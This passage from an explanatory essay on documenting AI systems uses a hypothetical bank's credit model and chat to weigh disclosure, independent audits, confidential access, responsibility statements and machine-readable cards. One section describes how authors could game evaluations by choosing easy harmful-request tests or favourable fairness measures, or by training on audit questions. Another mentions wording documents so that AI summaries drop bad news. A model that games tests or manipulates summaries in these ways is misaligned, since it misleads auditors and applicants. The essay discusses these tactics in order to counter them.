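A critic may still prefer a different measure of fairness from the one in the fourth item, and an examiner may think the measures in the seventh are inadequate, but they would now be arguing about a stated number or measure. Applicants can still check very little apart from the chat's refusals, so the bank should also name who checked each item and when.

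### Disclosures that nobody reads

The new description is more than five times as long as the old one, and most applicants will not read it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed research on the information that lenders, doctors and sellers must give people, and concluded that such rules regularly fail. For a rule to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and readers must find, understand and use it. Every new disclosure competes with other disclosures for attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

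Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a harm that is especially relevant to a self-description's list of known failures. A US court may strike out an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, but a customer who signed a form disclosing the term has a weaker case. A bank might similarly argue that it had warned self-employed applicants about its model. The warning should not excuse the bank from fixing the model or using a loan officer instead.

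In *TMI?*, a review of the 2014 book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of the evidence but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. He would judge each disclosure requirement by its results. He thinks a ban or a product standard will often work better when regulators know which choice is right for most people. For instance, if a model is too inaccurate for anyone to use, a supervisor should stop its use rather than only require the bank to publish the AUC.

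Ben-Shahar and Schneider also concede that people who make the same decision regularly become expert at it. This describes validators, examiners and corporate buyers far better than loan applicants. So mostly a few skilled readers use a self-description, and the public benefits only if those readers act on what they find. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model did so, as did the auditors who warned Rotterdam about its welfare model.

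Restaurant grading provides better evidence about intermediaries. Los Angeles County inspectors examine kitchens and summarize their findings in a grade posted in the window, which diners can use without reading a report. Bubb cites a study that found a 20% fall in food-borne illness after the county introduced the grades. A later study found no health benefit from similar grades in San Diego and New York, so an intermediary helps only if its grades are informative.

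Software may become another intermediary. In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher had language models simplify consumer contracts and privacy policies. The models cut the texts' length by 66.9% and reading time by almost 15 minutes, with little loss of essential information. A self-employed applicant could ask a chatbot which parts of the bank's description matter to them, and it should find the AUC of 0.62.

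The chatbot could not have found the figure if the bank had left it out, and no summary can make a vague phrase like "appropriate measures" checkable. *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, an earlier article by Arbel and Becher (2022), also warns that sophisticated companies could exploit these models. One way would presumably be to word a document so that the summary omits the bad news. Judges and policymakers might also become less vigilant too soon.

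### Writing to the test

San Diego's grades failed because nearly every restaurant got an A, and AI documents could fail for the same reason. If authors must attach a test to each claim, they may make only claims whose tests they can easily pass. The bank could fill its list of harmful requests with crude ones, or report the fairness measure on which its model looks best.

Vladimirova and colleagues, who proposed the Fairness Card, point out that many bias audits discard a model's refusals as missing data, although refusal rates can differ by gender, nationality and religion. If the bank's chat refused to discuss loans with 10% of customers from one country and 1% from another, an audit of the remaining answers might find no bias. The card therefore includes refusal rates by group.

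A fixed list of fields makes omissions easier to see, but it doesn't stop an author from choosing an easy test. To prevent that, someone else has to choose at least some of the questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures, set the criteria before seeing any results, and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Companies should promise not to view or train on the test questions without the auditors' consent. Auditors can plant distinctive "canary" data among the questions, which may later reveal that a model trained on them.

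These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Staff who know that the document reports refusals of harmful requests will work on refusals, perhaps at the expense of something no field covers. Outside tests can also be unreliable. In New York, a restaurant's inspection score in one year had little correlation with its later scores, and the researchers blamed the inspection system. The bank could have two testers measure the chat's refusal rate separately. If they got 95% and 70%, it should publish both figures and explain the difference.

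### Secrecy and tiers of access

Outside testers need access, but companies have good reasons to limit it. Publishing the requests that fooled the chat would help fraudsters, and publishing a full description of the scoring model would help competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many important details are legitimately confidential.

The bank can give different readers different amounts of evidence for the same claim:

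| Reader | What the reader gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The ten items, with who checked each one | Writing and updating them |
| Authorities and business customers | Test reports and known weaknesses, in confidence | Staff time and legal agreements |
| Validators and auditors | The model, data, logs and staff | Salaries, or an outside audit |

An outside audit of a credit-scoring model should cost much less than the estimated $300,000 or more for an audit of a leading AI company, and large banks already employ validators.

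Companies already share secrets before mergers, when a "clean team" may study a rival's confidential data but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse that data. AI auditors could likewise work on a company's premises or on monitored computers. A secure test environment protects both sides if it keeps the auditor from taking the model and the company from watching the test. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

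A company could still use secrecy as an excuse to withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. The bank should state which evidence it withholds from the public and who has seen that evidence.

Cost is a more serious problem for small firms because much of the work is the same whatever a firm's size. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example that some US states require vocational schools to report on as many as twenty topics, which burdens small schools more than large ones. A small lender that buys its scoring model could take most of the fields from the vendor, which needs to write them only once, but the lender would still have to test the model on its own borrowers.

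### Statements that fix responsibility

Some statements belong in a self-description even though no test could refute them. For example, the European Commission's *Article 47*, an online text of the AI Act's rule on declarations of conformity, states that a provider that draws up a declaration "shall assume responsibility" for the system's compliance. Signing the declaration changes the provider's legal position regardless of the system's quality.

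The bank could add: "The chief risk officer approved this description on November 30, 2026, and the bank is responsible for its accuracy." An applicant learns almost nothing about the model from this statement, but an officer who risks a penalty may check the other items more carefully. If an item is false, the bank can't easily blame the seller or a junior employee. The bank should keep such statements separate from its test results so that readers don't mistake them for evidence of the model's quality.

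### Documents that software can read

The expiry field works only if somebody notices that the model has changed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that a model's documentation is rarely updated after major changes to its abilities or safeguards.

Software could help if each claim had its own labeled field, with the version, test date and result in a fixed format. Little of this exists yet. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards were PDFs or web pages and that very few had a structure software could use. Programs can download Hugging Face model cards automatically, as *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) did to compare them with the templates in a draft standard from September 2025, but they can't necessarily find a particular fact in a card.

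The text of EU law goes further. The declaration of conformity must be machine-readable, and public entries in the database of high-risk systems should be too, under the European Commission's *Article 71*. The database has a website, but the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* page is labelled "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept".

Other ideas appear to be only research proposals:

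- *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) divides a model card into 217 items with evidence attached. A company would hold back a release if the card was too incomplete.
- *Policy Cards* (2025) would put the rules for an AI agent into a format that software can read, including when the agent must hand a case to a person. An auditor could then compare the agent's logs with its rules.
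- *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has a language model write cards from the files that developers publish with a model. In a trial on 48 models, over half of the cards were fully correct and most of the remaining errors were minor.

A language model could fill in many blank fields with little effort, but a person would still have to check for errors, and the model can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran. A list of 217 items also brings back the problem of length, unless software does most of the reading.

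Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which an audit's conclusion lapses when the conditions it depends on change. Similarly, an aviation organization that no longer meets the requirements after a change must seek an amendment to its certificate. Such a system would be harder to run for AI models because developers update them much more often.

As a simpler first step, the bank could run a program every night to compare the model name and date in the chat's request log with those in the first item of the description. If they differed, the program would mark the public description as out of date and alert the validators. This check would catch a move to version 4 of model X within a day, but not changes the seller made under the old name. To catch those changes, the bank would still need its weekly comparison of answers.
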